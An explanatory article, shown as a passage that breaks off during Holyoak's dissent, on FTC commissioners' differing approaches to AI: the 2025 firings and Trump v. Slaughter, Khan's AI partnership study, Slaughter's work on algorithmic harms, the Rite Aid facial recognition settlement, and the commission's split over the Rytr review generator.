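# Federal Trade Commission commissioners and their differing views on AI

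## How does the FTC act on AI, and why did its membership change?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces federal consumer-protection law and, alongside the Department of Justice, competition law. Congress created it in 1914. It now enforces about 80 statutes, by Chief Justice John Roberts's count in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). None of them is a general law on AI. The FTC mostly acts against AI companies under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices and unfair methods of competition. Section 5 is not specific to AI and also applies to products such as diet pills and used cars.

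Five commissioners decide by majority vote how to use that power. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they serve staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Under the statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

The commission had three Democrats and two Republicans when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. In December 2026 it has two Republicans and three empty seats. Trump fired two of the Democrats in March 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 2026. The FTC's approach to AI changed over the same period, but the order of events gives some reason to be cautious about attributing that change to the firings.

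### What a commissioner can do about AI

An FTC case usually starts with the agency's staff, who investigate a company and can demand documents and testimony from it. If they think the company broke the law, they recommend a complaint, the formal document that accuses it. The commissioners then vote on the complaint, and they need only "reason to believe" that the company broke the law. The FTC has to prove the violation later, before an in-house judge or in federal court.

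Many companies settle before that point. The commissioners then vote on a consent order, a binding settlement in which a company accepts restrictions, usually without admitting it broke the law. The order commonly lasts 20 years, and a company that violates it faces civil penalties. An AI developer might have to stop making a claim about its product's accuracy, or delete a model it trained on data it should not have had.

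In consumer cases the commissioners apply two tests, deception and unfairness. Deception is a representation, omission or practice that is material (likely to affect a buyer's choice) and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. For example, a company might sell a chatbot as the equal of a lawyer without having tested it against one. Unfairness is conduct that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A store might meet this test if its facial recognition kept flagging innocent shoppers as thieves and the shoppers did not know it was scanning them.

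Unfairness leaves more room for disagreement than deception, because two commissioners can agree on every fact and still weigh the harm against the benefit differently. But deception cases can also be hard to decide. In the case of Rytr, an AI writing service, the commissioners split over when the maker of a general-purpose tool should be responsible for what its customers write with it.

The commission can also act without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In a 6(b) study, named after a section of the FTC Act, it compels companies to supply information, such as how they test a chatbot before children use it. It can also issue a policy statement explaining how it reads the law, as it did on AI in 2026. A policy statement does not bind courts, but companies and their lawyers plan around it. Both 6(b) studies and policy statements need a majority vote.

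Acting alone, a commissioner can only publish a separate statement giving reasons for agreeing with a decision (a concurrence) or opposing it (a dissent). Commissioners in the minority have often done this, as Democratic senators reminded a nominee in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). A dissent doesn't change the decision, but the company's lawyers, judges and a later majority can use its arguments. Dissents are also the main public evidence of what individual commissioners think about AI.

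The chair has one vote, like every other commissioner, but also directs the staff, manages the budget, picks the bureau heads (subject to the commission's approval) and largely decides what comes up for a vote and when. The president chooses the chair from among the sitting commissioners, without a Senate vote. A new president can therefore redirect the agency's staff on the first day, before any seat changes hands. On the day he took office, Trump did so by making Andrew Ferguson, a Republican already on the commission, its chair.

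The commission can still act when seats are vacant. Under its rules, a quorum is a majority of the members who are in office and have not recused themselves from a matter, so two commissioners can exercise the same powers as five.

### The six commissioners

| Commissioner | Party | In office | How the commissioner left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lina Khan | Democrat | June 2021 to early 2025 (chair until January 2025) | Resigned after Trump named a new chair |
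| Rebecca Kelly Slaughter | Democrat | May 2018 to March 2025 | Trump fired her; she sued and lost |
| Alvaro Bedoya | Democrat | May 2022 to March 2025 | Trump fired him; he sued, then formally resigned |
| Andrew Ferguson | Republican | Since April 2024 (chair since January 2025) | Still in office |
| Melissa Holyoak | Republican | March 2024 to November 2025 | Left to become U.S. attorney for Utah |
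| Mark Meador | Republican | Since April 2025 | Still in office |

The limit of three members per party had made it routine for presidents to nominate commissioners from the other party. Trump first nominated Slaughter, a Democrat, in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. Joe Biden nominated Ferguson and Holyoak, both Republicans. The Senate Commerce Committee considered their nominations and Slaughter's for a second term at a single hearing in September 2023, which its chair opened (Cantwell, 2023, *Opening Statement*).

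Khan's departure was also routine. A chair customarily resigns when a new president picks someone else for the role, and she left within weeks. That left two Democrats, Slaughter and Bedoya, and two Republicans, Ferguson and Holyoak, while Trump's nominee, Meador, awaited Senate confirmation.

### The firings and the lawsuit

On February 18, 2025, Trump issued an executive order claiming presidential supervision and control of the entire executive branch, including independent agencies. On March 18 he fired Slaughter and Bedoya. In his letters to them, he wrote that their continued service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities and that he was removing them under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out presidential power. He did not accuse either of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

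Both commissioners called the firings illegal and sued to get their jobs back. In an NPR interview that autumn, Slaughter said it was vital for the Supreme Court to preserve the agency's independence, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Bedoya dropped out of the litigation early. He formally resigned from the commission after the suit began, and the district court dismissed his claims as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. By then he had "taken another job," as a senator put it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *FTC Oversight Hearing Transcript* (2026).

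The firings do not appear to have been about AI. Neither the Supreme Court's account of them nor the passages it quotes from the letters mention AI. "Priorities" is broad enough to include AI policy, along with everything else the FTC does. But Trump also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe toys, where AI is a side issue at most. Together with the February order, that pattern points to a general campaign for presidential control, with no sign of a dispute over how the FTC should treat AI companies.

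Republicans could have won commission votes without the firings. The Senate, which their party controlled, confirmed Meador in April 2025, and his arrival would have given them a three-to-two majority. The firings made it three to nothing, as Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee complained, and removed the two minority members, who had access to the staff's work and could publish dissents from inside the agency.

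The firings may also have made the remaining members less secure, since the president could fire them too. The same Democrats reported that Meador, at his nomination hearing, would not commit to refusing an illegal order from the president. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the threat of removal affects votes, because Republicans who owe their positions to Trump might well have voted his way without it.

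Slaughter won in the lower courts. On July 17, 2025, a federal district court in Washington ruled that her removal was unlawful and barred officials from interfering with her work. The judge considered the question settled by *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that upheld the rule that FTC commissioners can be removed only for cause. On September 2, a divided appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, finding that the government had no prospect of winning on appeal while the 1935 precedent stood.

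The Supreme Court soon signaled that it might change the precedent. Its interim order of September 22, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), kept Slaughter out of office by suspending the district court's ruling. The Court also took up the case before the appeals court had decided it. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, warning that the president could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence" (quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). The justices heard arguments in December and ruled for Trump, six to three, on June 29, 2026.

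### Why the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*

The 1935 case began much as Slaughter's did. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a more sympathetic FTC and fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner appointed by Herbert Hoover, without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for back pay. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, holding that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power." The justices reasoned that the agency was helping Congress when it investigated and reported, and the courts when it advised on antitrust remedies, so its members did not have to answer to the president.

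Roberts, writing for the majority in 2026, started from Article II, which vests the executive power in one president and obliges him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The president needs officers to do this, and Roberts argued that a president cannot be responsible for officers he cannot remove. He relied on the First Congress, which created the first executive departments in 1789 on the assumption that the president could dismiss their heads by himself. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could fire a postmaster.

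Roberts then turned to the premise of *Humphrey's* and reviewed the later cases that had weakened it. In 1976 the Court treated lawsuits to enforce the law as an executive function, and in 1983 it took the same view of rules that agencies write under powers from Congress. In 1988, in *Morrison v. Olson*, it conceded that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive at least to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend *Humphrey's* to new kinds of agency.

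Courts normally keep a precedent unless they have good reason to drop it, and Roberts thought every such reason applied to *Humphrey's Executor*. He found the decision poorly reasoned and inconsistent with later cases, and he noted that lower courts could not agree on which agencies it covered. Congress had relied on it, but he discounted that reliance because he thought Congress had used the decision only to take power that belonged to the president. He wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

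Roberts applied this to the FTC in barely two pages. He held that the agency exercises executive power when it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases in-house, and sues companies for penalties and refunds. These powers also give the FTC its leverage over AI companies. The 6(b) study fits his description least well. He repeated an older distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which may only assist Congress. An agency that only conducted studies might still be able to have members protected from removal, but the FTC does much more than that. Roberts also left open the position of the Federal Reserve.

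Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this should have been "a profoundly easy case" because the precedent concerned the same agency and the same words in the same statute. She disputed that the FTC's powers had grown too much for the precedent to apply, since the FTC of 1935 could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions. If Congress had since given the agency too much power, she argued, the Court could strike down the excess and leave the commissioners' protection in place.

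She also read the history differently. The debate of 1789, she said, was about whether the president needed the Senate's consent to remove an officer, and it did not settle whether Congress could limit his reasons for doing so. *Myers* was also about Senate consent. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and it gives Congress the power to create offices. From 1887 onward, Congresses and presidents of both parties had used that power to create dozens of agencies structured like the FTC. Roberts answered that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress cannot limit the president's reasons for using it, just as it cannot limit his pardons.

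The dissent is weakest on the premise that *Humphrey's* rested on, that the FTC exercises no executive power. Roberts pointed out that neither Slaughter nor the dissenters claimed this was true of today's FTC. Sotomayor replied that the Court had given up that premise in *Morrison* and still upheld removal protection for a special prosecutor who plainly did executive work. *Morrison* supports both sides, because the Court conceded that the old reasoning was wrong about the FTC but kept the kind of protection that reasoning had supported, though for a more junior class of officer.

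Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion may be the most telling one for AI companies. He agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress gave agencies such as the FTC very open-ended powers, he wrote, perhaps because it believed that no president would control them directly. One of his examples was the power to define and outlaw "unfair or deceptive" practices, the language that the FTC applies to AI. The president now controls that power, and Gorsuch imagined a business out of favor with the White House suddenly finding one of its long-standing practices banned by FTC rule. He wants the Court to limit how much lawmaking Congress may delegate. If his colleagues agreed, the FTC could lose some of its room to write rules for new technology, whoever its members were.

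### What remains of the three-member limit

The ruling removes the protection against dismissal but does not change the limit on party membership. Roberts noted that in similar earlier cases the Court struck down only the invalid removal clause and kept the rest of the statute, although nobody had asked the justices to decide that point here. Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* that the limit was still law in December 2026.

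The FTC's party limit constrains presidents much less than it used to. The law lets one party hold at most three of the five seats, but it doesn't reserve the other two for anyone. For decades, presidents filled those two with members of the opposing party, who could then stay for their full terms. A president can now fire those members or never nominate them, and a commission of three Republicans and two vacancies is legal. The limit would matter only if a president tried to add a fourth member of the same party.

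The commission has also been short of Republicans. Holyoak left in November 2025 to become U.S. attorney for Utah, according to *Former Subprime Auto Lender Tapped for FTC* (Dayen, 2026), and Ferguson and Meador have been the only members since. In January 2026 Trump chose David MacNeil, the chief executive of the car-mat company WeatherTech, for the open Republican seat. The nomination ended in early November without Senate confirmation. Dayen writes that MacNeil withdrew, while Godoy reports that the president withdrew the nomination. Both accounts can be true, because the president formally withdraws a nomination even when the nominee wants out.

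Trump then nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who had been Holyoak's chief of staff and has run the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection since Ferguson appointed him in February 2025. He would be the third Republican commissioner. Adding him would probably change less than one might expect from a third vote, because he already directs the staff who bring the agency's consumer cases, and both sitting members are Republicans too.

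The administration is in a hurry because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and pending nominations lapse when the session ends. The Senate scheduled Mufarrige's hearing for December 1, 2026. He still needs votes in the Commerce Committee and the full Senate, and no report of either had appeared by December 5.

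## What did Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya want the FTC to do about AI?

The three Democrats agreed that the laws the FTC already enforced applied to AI, and wanted the agency to use them early. Khan's main concern was that a few large companies would control the industry. Slaughter wrote about algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and wanted the FTC to write rules for them. Bedoya, who had co-written a 2016 report on police facial recognition, focused on the people a system misjudges and on what its owner should have done to prevent that.

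### Khan's case for acting early

Khan set out her position in a New York Times essay in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She began with the internet companies of the 2000s, arguing that weak policy and enforcement had let power concentrate in a few firms, "at extraordinary cost to our privacy and security," as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Chair Warns Of Dangers Posed By AI, Calls For Timely Regulation*. She thought the country was again at "a key decision point," according to *Khan*, a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Her argument was largely about timing. An agency can keep a young market open fairly easily, but once customers and suppliers depend on a few companies, it has to try to undo what those companies have built.

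She expected AI to harm consumers by making fraud more convincing and by helping companies discriminate. Fortune (2023) reported that she also expected it to strengthen companies that were already dominant. Building a large model takes a great deal of data, as well as advanced chips, which most developers rent through a cloud computing provider. A handful of firms control much of this supply, and some of them also sell their own AI models. Such a firm could favor its own models or charge rivals more for computing.

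Khan saw no need to wait for an AI statute. At a Manhattan bookstore soon after the essay came out, she warned AI companies that existing laws against fraud applied to them, CIO Dive reported. Her point about fraud is hard to dispute.

The essay was less clear about what the FTC would do. One critic, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly*, complained of finding neither the regulatory issue nor the "here's how" that the essay's headline promised. The complaint seems fair to me about the essay, but a year later Khan was more specific about her targets. She wanted to pursue the "mob boss" ahead of "the henchmen at the bottom," according to Fortune's *FTC Chair Lina Khan plans to go after Big Tech’s ‘mob boss’* (2024).

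### The study of AI partnerships

Khan's main step on AI competition was a 6(b) study, which the commission opened in January 2024. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Khan wanted to know whether such partnerships let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access," O'Brien (2024) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*.

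FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) on January 17, 2025, three days before Khan lost the chair. Using public reports, they calculated that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

The developers had agreed to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's own cloud services, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending." Anthropic, for example, had reportedly committed in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. The developers also got discounted computing and access to the cloud companies' business customers. In return, the investors got equity and a share of revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. Some investors could also see the developer's finances and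 technical work, even though they were building competing models.

The staff thought these terms might cause three problems. A cloud company might reserve scarce computing power for its partner, leaving other developers without enough. The partner might find it hard to move to another cloud because it had spending commitments and had adapted its software to one company's machines. And the cloud company might use what it learned from its partner to improve its own products.

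The companies' internal documents gave the first worry some support. One cloud provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing. But chips were scarce everywhere that year, so the document doesn't show that the partnerships caused the shortage. The staff did not know whether the shortage had continued.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They wrote that judging the effect on competition would take evidence from other companies in the market and was beyond the scope of their work. The study fell well short of establishing the harm Khan feared, but Steidler goes too far in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* by concluding that it "found nothing" and comparing it to an acquittal, because the study was not a trial. Khan was more confident than her staff. In the FTC announcement, she said the report "sheds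 light on" how such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

All five commissioners voted to release the report, but both Republicans dissented from one chapter, "Areas to Watch," which set out possible problems. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about an industry. He advised readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism." He was right that the evidence was narrow, though the staff had said so and had presented the problems only as possibilities.

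Ferguson also warned the commission not to "charge headlong to regulate AI," because doing so could strangle the technology or drive it to hostile countries. In the same paragraph he wrote, much as Khan might have, that the FTC must make sure large technology companies did not blunt a competitive threat by controlling AI developers. He and Holyoak joined each other's statements. In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she found the report useful and added a concern Khan had not raised, that contracts between cloud companies and AI developers might include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products. These statements suggest that the two parties were closer on the power of large technology companies than on how much the government should do about AI.

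### Slaughter's case for rules

Slaughter had published her views before the chatbot boom. *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021) dealt mainly with software that scores and sorts people. She wrote it in the first person, with help from two members of her staff, and listed six kinds of harm.

Three of the six harms come from bad design. First, a developer may use faulty inputs, as Amazon did when it trained a hiring tool on résumés that came mostly from men. The tool kept marking women down, and Amazon abandoned it. Second, a system may draw faulty conclusions from sound data. Slaughter's example was a product that claimed to measure more than 60 personality traits from a 30-second video of a job applicant. Third, a company may fail to test what it has built.

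Slaughter's best example of poor testing was an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical care. It used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. White patients spent more than equally sick Black patients, so the algorithm favored them, and researchers estimated that this cut the number of Black patients it selected by more than half. The researchers found the flaw by checking who got the extra care. They worked with the manufacturer and reduced the bias by 84%. The case supports her view that companies can find and fix such problems without fully understanding how a model works.

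The other three harms can come from algorithms that work as intended. A lender may discriminate by proxy, for example by using zip codes that correlate with race. Companies may collect ever more personal data to hold people's attention and influence what they do. Slaughter called this surveillance capitalism, a term she borrowed from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. And a dominant firm's store of data may improve its algorithms so much that newcomers can't catch up. Slaughter raised this last concern before Khan did, but she gave much more of the article to discrimination.

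Slaughter thought the FTC could act against many of these practices under Section 5 and the credit laws it enforces. "'Because AI' is neither an explanation nor an excuse," she wrote. Credit rules generally stop lenders outside the mortgage market from collecting data on borrowers' race, but they make an exception for a lender that wants to test itself for bias. Few lenders used the exception. Slaughter wanted the FTC to encourage lenders to use it and to treat a failure to test as a sign of indifference.

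She admitted that the unfairness test was "an imperfect tool" for discrimination, because the injury can be hard to establish and the FTC must also consider whether consumers could have avoided it and whether benefits outweighed it. The agency also brings cases only after the harm has occurred. She therefore wanted a rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which lets the commission define unfair or deceptive practices in advance for a whole market. A rule on algorithms might require companies to explain automated decisions, audit their systems and correct errors.

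The procedure is slow. The FTC must have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent, invite comments before it drafts a rule, notify Congress and hold hearings on disputed facts. A rule also cannot ban conduct that the FTC Act does not already prohibit. In August 2022, the commission asked for comments on a possible rule about commercial surveillance, but it had not proposed one by the time Khan left.

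### Deleting models

Slaughter also promoted a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. If a company obtains data illegally, the FTC can require it to delete both the data and any model it built with them. Deleting only the data would let the company keep most of what it gained, since a trained model still works without the original data.

Slaughter's main example was Everalbum, a photo-storage company. The FTC alleged that the company had broken its promises to users about when it would apply facial recognition to their pictures. In a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the improperly obtained data and the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos and videos. Slaughter's message to other companies was that it was "not worth it" to train AI this way.

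The remedy did not begin with Khan, because Republicans held the majority on the commission when it reached the Everalbum settlement in the last days of Trump's first term. The remedy suits that case because the link between the photos and the models was direct. It would be much harsher for a developer that had trained one large model on thousands of sources, only some of them illegally obtained. The FTC's legal standard requires a remedy to be reasonably related to the violation, which leaves room to argue about such a case.

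### Bedoya and the Rite Aid case

In April 2023 Bedoya gave a speech on generative AI to a conference of privacy professionals. "The reality is AI is regulated," he said, according to *IAPP GPS 2023* (Duball, 2023), citing Section 5, civil rights law and the statutes on fair credit and housing. He expected companies to argue that they can't answer for a product nobody can fully understand or predict. He said the commission had "historically not responded well" to such black-box claims, and had often acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks.

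The law firm Perkins Coie (2023) reported from the same conference that Bedoya saw no "existential threats" to society from generative AI. He also thought experts who dryly corrected excited press coverage missed the legal point, because the legal question is how ordinary people understand a product.

In the Rite Aid case of December 2023, the FTC applied this reasoning to an older kind of AI. From 2012 to 2020, the drugstore chain used facial recognition in some of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC (2023) described the system in its complaint. Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, with many of the pictures taken from blurry camera footage. Cameras in the stores compared each shopper's face with the list, and the system scored every possible match. If the score passed a threshold, employees got an alert on their phones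 with the shopper's picture, the watchlist picture and an instruction, but usually not the score. The most common instruction was to approach the person and ask them to leave, and to call the police if they refused.

The system made thousands of false matches. One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair." Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of another false match.

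The FTC alleged five failures:

- Rite Aid did not consider the risks of misidentifying people, including higher error rates for some races and for women.
- It did not test the technology before using it, although its first supplier expressly refused to vouch for its accuracy.
- It let employees add poor pictures to the watchlist, against its own policy.
- It barely trained the employees who acted on the alerts.
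- It did not track errors afterward. Employees left about two-thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome over one period of several months.

About 80% of Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group. Alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong.

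The facts fit the unfairness test fairly well. Shoppers were humiliated, searched and banned from a store where some needed to buy medicine. They could not avoid the system because Rite Aid did not inform them and told employees to keep it secret. The FTC gave much less attention to the system's benefits, asserting in one sentence that they did not outweigh the harm and giving no estimate of how much theft the system prevented.

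Rite Aid settled under an order that banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, according to the FTC. If the company uses such a system again, it must test for bias, tell people when it adds them to a watchlist, and shut the system down if it can't control the risks. The FTC said the program ran in hundreds of stores, but Rite Aid called it a pilot in "a limited number of stores" and said it had ended the program more than three years earlier, VentureBeat reported.

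The vote was 3–0. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya were the only commissioners at the time, so the vote doesn't show what Republicans thought of the case.

Bedoya wanted the Rite Aid order to set a standard for other companies. In a separate statement, he called it "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Ensuring ethical AI*, 2024). He read Section 5 as requiring reasonable precautions from any company that automates important decisions about people's lives, whether or not it uses facial recognition.

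### Did they stretch the law?

Critics objected that the Democrats were using old statutes to regulate a technology Congress had not asked them to regulate, and that this discouraged new products. After the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page investigative letter in 2023, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC’s Hands off Artificial Intelligence* accused the agency of trying to involve itself in every part of the economy. Some lawyers also doubt that "unfairness" covers discrimination, since Congress addressed discrimination in separate civil rights laws. They add that courts expect Congress to clearly authorize a major power before an agency claims it.

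The Democrats answered that Congress wrote Section 5 in general terms so that the FTC could apply it to new practices. The Rite Aid case supports their argument well. A store that wrongly accuses customers of theft injures them whether the mistake comes from a guard or a camera, and the FTC could have made most of its case without the figures on race.

The objection is stronger against Bedoya's use of the order. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy and settled, so no court decided whether Section 5 required all those precautions. Yet he presented them as a minimum for other companies. The kind of rule Slaughter wanted would have let those companies comment first. Bedoya seems to have seen limits to what the FTC could do alone. He urged legislators who wanted stronger protection against biometric surveillance to write it into law, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend.

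It is harder to say whether the program discouraged new products. Rite Aid says it stopped using facial recognition before the FTC began investigating, and the partnerships study imposed no restrictions. But companies rarely announce that they dropped a product for fear of the FTC, so the lack of visible examples is only weak evidence against such an effect. Khan replied that doing too little also does harm, because dominant firms can keep new products out of the market.

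### Since leaving office

Khan returned to that argument in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap AI model. In another New York Times essay, "Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants," she called DeepSeek's breakthrough "the canary in the coal mine," according to AlterNet's *'Canary in the coal mine'*. She said the dominance of large American companies had left the country exposed to such a rival.

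Steidler, in *Lina Khan’s Obsessive, Out-the-Door Tech Bashing Op-Ed*, thought Khan was contradicting herself, since the tech giants could hardly be crushing competition while a small company overtook them. Both claims can be true if companies that face little competition at home become complacent. But DeepSeek counts somewhat against Khan's 2023 essay. If a newcomer with far less money could build a competitive model, control over chips and cloud computing is a weaker barrier than she had suggested.

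By June 2026 Khan was leading a new Center for Law and the Economy at Columbia Law School, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lina Khan's career rehab* (2026), a hostile opinion piece. After Slaughter and Bedoya left the FTC, their main public fight was over their removal, not AI.

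## Why did the commissioners split over Rytr and other AI cases?

In September 2024 all five commissioners agreed that a company may not lie about what its AI product can do. They disagreed, in the case of the AI writing service Rytr, about whether a company breaks the law by selling an AI tool that its customers could use to lie. The commission approved a settlement with Rytr 3–2 in 2024 and cancelled it 2–0 in 2025, based on the same complaint.

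### The tool and the charges

Rytr's service had 43 tools for writing emails, advertisements, story plots and other text. From April 2021 one of them was called "Testimonial & Review." According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user picked a language and a tone, typed in a few words and asked for up to three versions, and the software made up the other details. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo," and got a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another asked about a roof inspection and got a review by a supposed professional roofer who had used the company for over two years.

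Unlimited output cost $29 a month. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had generated over 10,000 reviews each, 114 over 1,000 each, and 630 over 100 each. One subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022. Another generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC accused Rytr of deception under a theory called means and instrumentalities, which makes a supplier liable for giving others the means to deceive consumers. It also accused Rytr of unfairness, saying the tool was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that would mislead buyers and take sales from honest businesses.

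Rytr settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr did not have to pay anything or give up its other tools. It had already stopped offering the review tool when the FTC announced the settlement on September 25, 2024. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya voted for the settlement, and Ferguson and Holyoak voted against it. After a public comment period, the commission made the order final on December 16, again by a 3–2 vote, the FTC reported.

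### The majority's case

The FTC's announcement lists no statement by any of the three Democrats. The best sources for their reasoning are the complaint and the letters the commission later sent to people who commented on the settlement.

The FTC concluded that the "likely only use" of Rytr's review tool was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Reviews are useful to buyers because they describe real customers' experiences, but the tool did not require users to enter anything about their own experience, as the consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024) pointed out in support of the case. The software invented details that a buyer would care about, so anyone who posted the text unchanged would almost certainly be posting something false. It also offered an unlimited supply of reviews, which is mainly useful to someone faking them, since an honest customer who wants help with wording needs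 only a few.

The majority also had some legal support for acting before anyone could identify a victim. Unfairness covers conduct that is "likely to cause" substantial injury, and even Ferguson accepted that the FTC can prove deception without showing that it fooled a particular consumer. Consumer Reports (2024) called the injury "substantial and foreseeable."

Critics said the FTC was punishing a company merely for offering a service that others could misuse. In its letters, the FTC (2024) replied that the case was narrow and denied that simply offering a review generator would break the law. It pointed to the service's minimal input and unlimited output, and to the subscribers who had generated thousands of reviews. It also rejected a request from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, to make Rytr assess the impact of its AI services. But the FTC did not explain in the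 letters how another company could stay within the law, such as whether a cap of 100 reviews a month would have been enough.

### Ferguson's dissent

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traced means-and-instrumentalities liability to a 1922 Supreme Court case. A manufacturer had sold clothing falsely labeled as wool. The retailers knew the labels were false, so the manufacturer argued that it had not deceived anyone. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the retailers the means to defraud their customers.

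According to Ferguson, the FTC had traditionally used the theory in two kinds of case. In one, a supplier sells something that is inherently deceptive or has no use except breaking the law, such as mislabeled art or punch boards made for illegal lotteries. In the other, a supplier produces misleading marketing material that others repeat to consumers, as the organizers of a pyramid scheme do. He thought Rytr fit neither, because it had made no false statements and its customers could use the tool to write honest reviews as well as fake ones.

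He argued that if the possibility of misuse were enough to break the law, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking it too. He compared the case to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Betamax video recorders. People could use the recorders to infringe copyright, but the Court did not hold the manufacturer liable, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses.

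The majority had tried to answer this objection by alleging that the review tool had little or no legitimate use. Ferguson said he might have supported the case if that were true, but he found no facts in the complaint to back the allegation. He thought the tool had an obvious legitimate use, which was to give the many people who find reviews hard to write a first draft they could correct before posting.

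He would still hold suppliers of general-purpose tools liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to deceive people. In a 1963 case, a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a company that used it to mislead buyers. The clockmaker knew and did nothing, and an appeals court held it liable.

The FTC had recently accepted this limit. It had planned to penalize suppliers in a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, but commenters warned that this would penalize companies that didn't know what their customers were doing. In early 2024 the commission dropped that part and proposed a version limited to suppliers who knew or had reason to know of the misuse. Khan gave the example of a developer who designed software to make deepfakes of tax officials and "knew or should have known" that scammers would use it. The SIIA's *Letter to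 FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from a software trade association, used her example to argue against the Rytr order, because the developer's tool was designed to deceive, while Rytr's also had lawful uses.

Ferguson also thought the case was against the public interest because it was too early to regulate AI aggressively. He wrote that nobody yet understood the technology's potential, and that this was "a reason to stay our hand." He had made the argument at more length six days earlier, when he voted to publish an FTC report on social media companies but dissented from its section on AI. The report called for comprehensive federal AI legislation. Ferguson replied that existing laws protected people whether a human or a computer made the decision, and that early regulation would entrench the largest technology companies and drive developers abroad. He allowed that a federal AI law might be appropriate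 one day.

In that earlier statement, he relied partly on the ban on intentional discrimination. That ban does not fully address Slaughter's concern, because some of her main examples, such as the algorithm that chose patients for extra care, involved no intent to discriminate.

His last objection to the Rytr case was based on the First Amendment. Rytr's product helps people write, and he argued that the majority's theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it for a fake review. Courts do not protect misleading commercial speech, so the FTC can punish people who post fake reviews. But banning a tool also affects people who would have used it honestly, and how serious that is depends on how many honest users the tool had.

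### Holyoak's dissent

Ferguson left the unfairness charge to Holyoak (2024), who addressed it in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She first objected that the FTC had not alleged that anyone posted any of the drafts. It had assumed that users copied them without checking or changing them. She thought the tool's design suggested otherwise, since a user who meant to post text blindly would not need three versions to compare.

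Her main objection was that the FTC had failed to weigh the tool's benefits, which the majority dismissed in a few words. She argued that the tool saved time, and that other shoppers benefited if it led people to post honest reviews they would not otherwise have written. Even an inaccurate draft could help, because the owner who read that the shampoo had reduced shedding might remember that her dog was shedding more and add that to her review.

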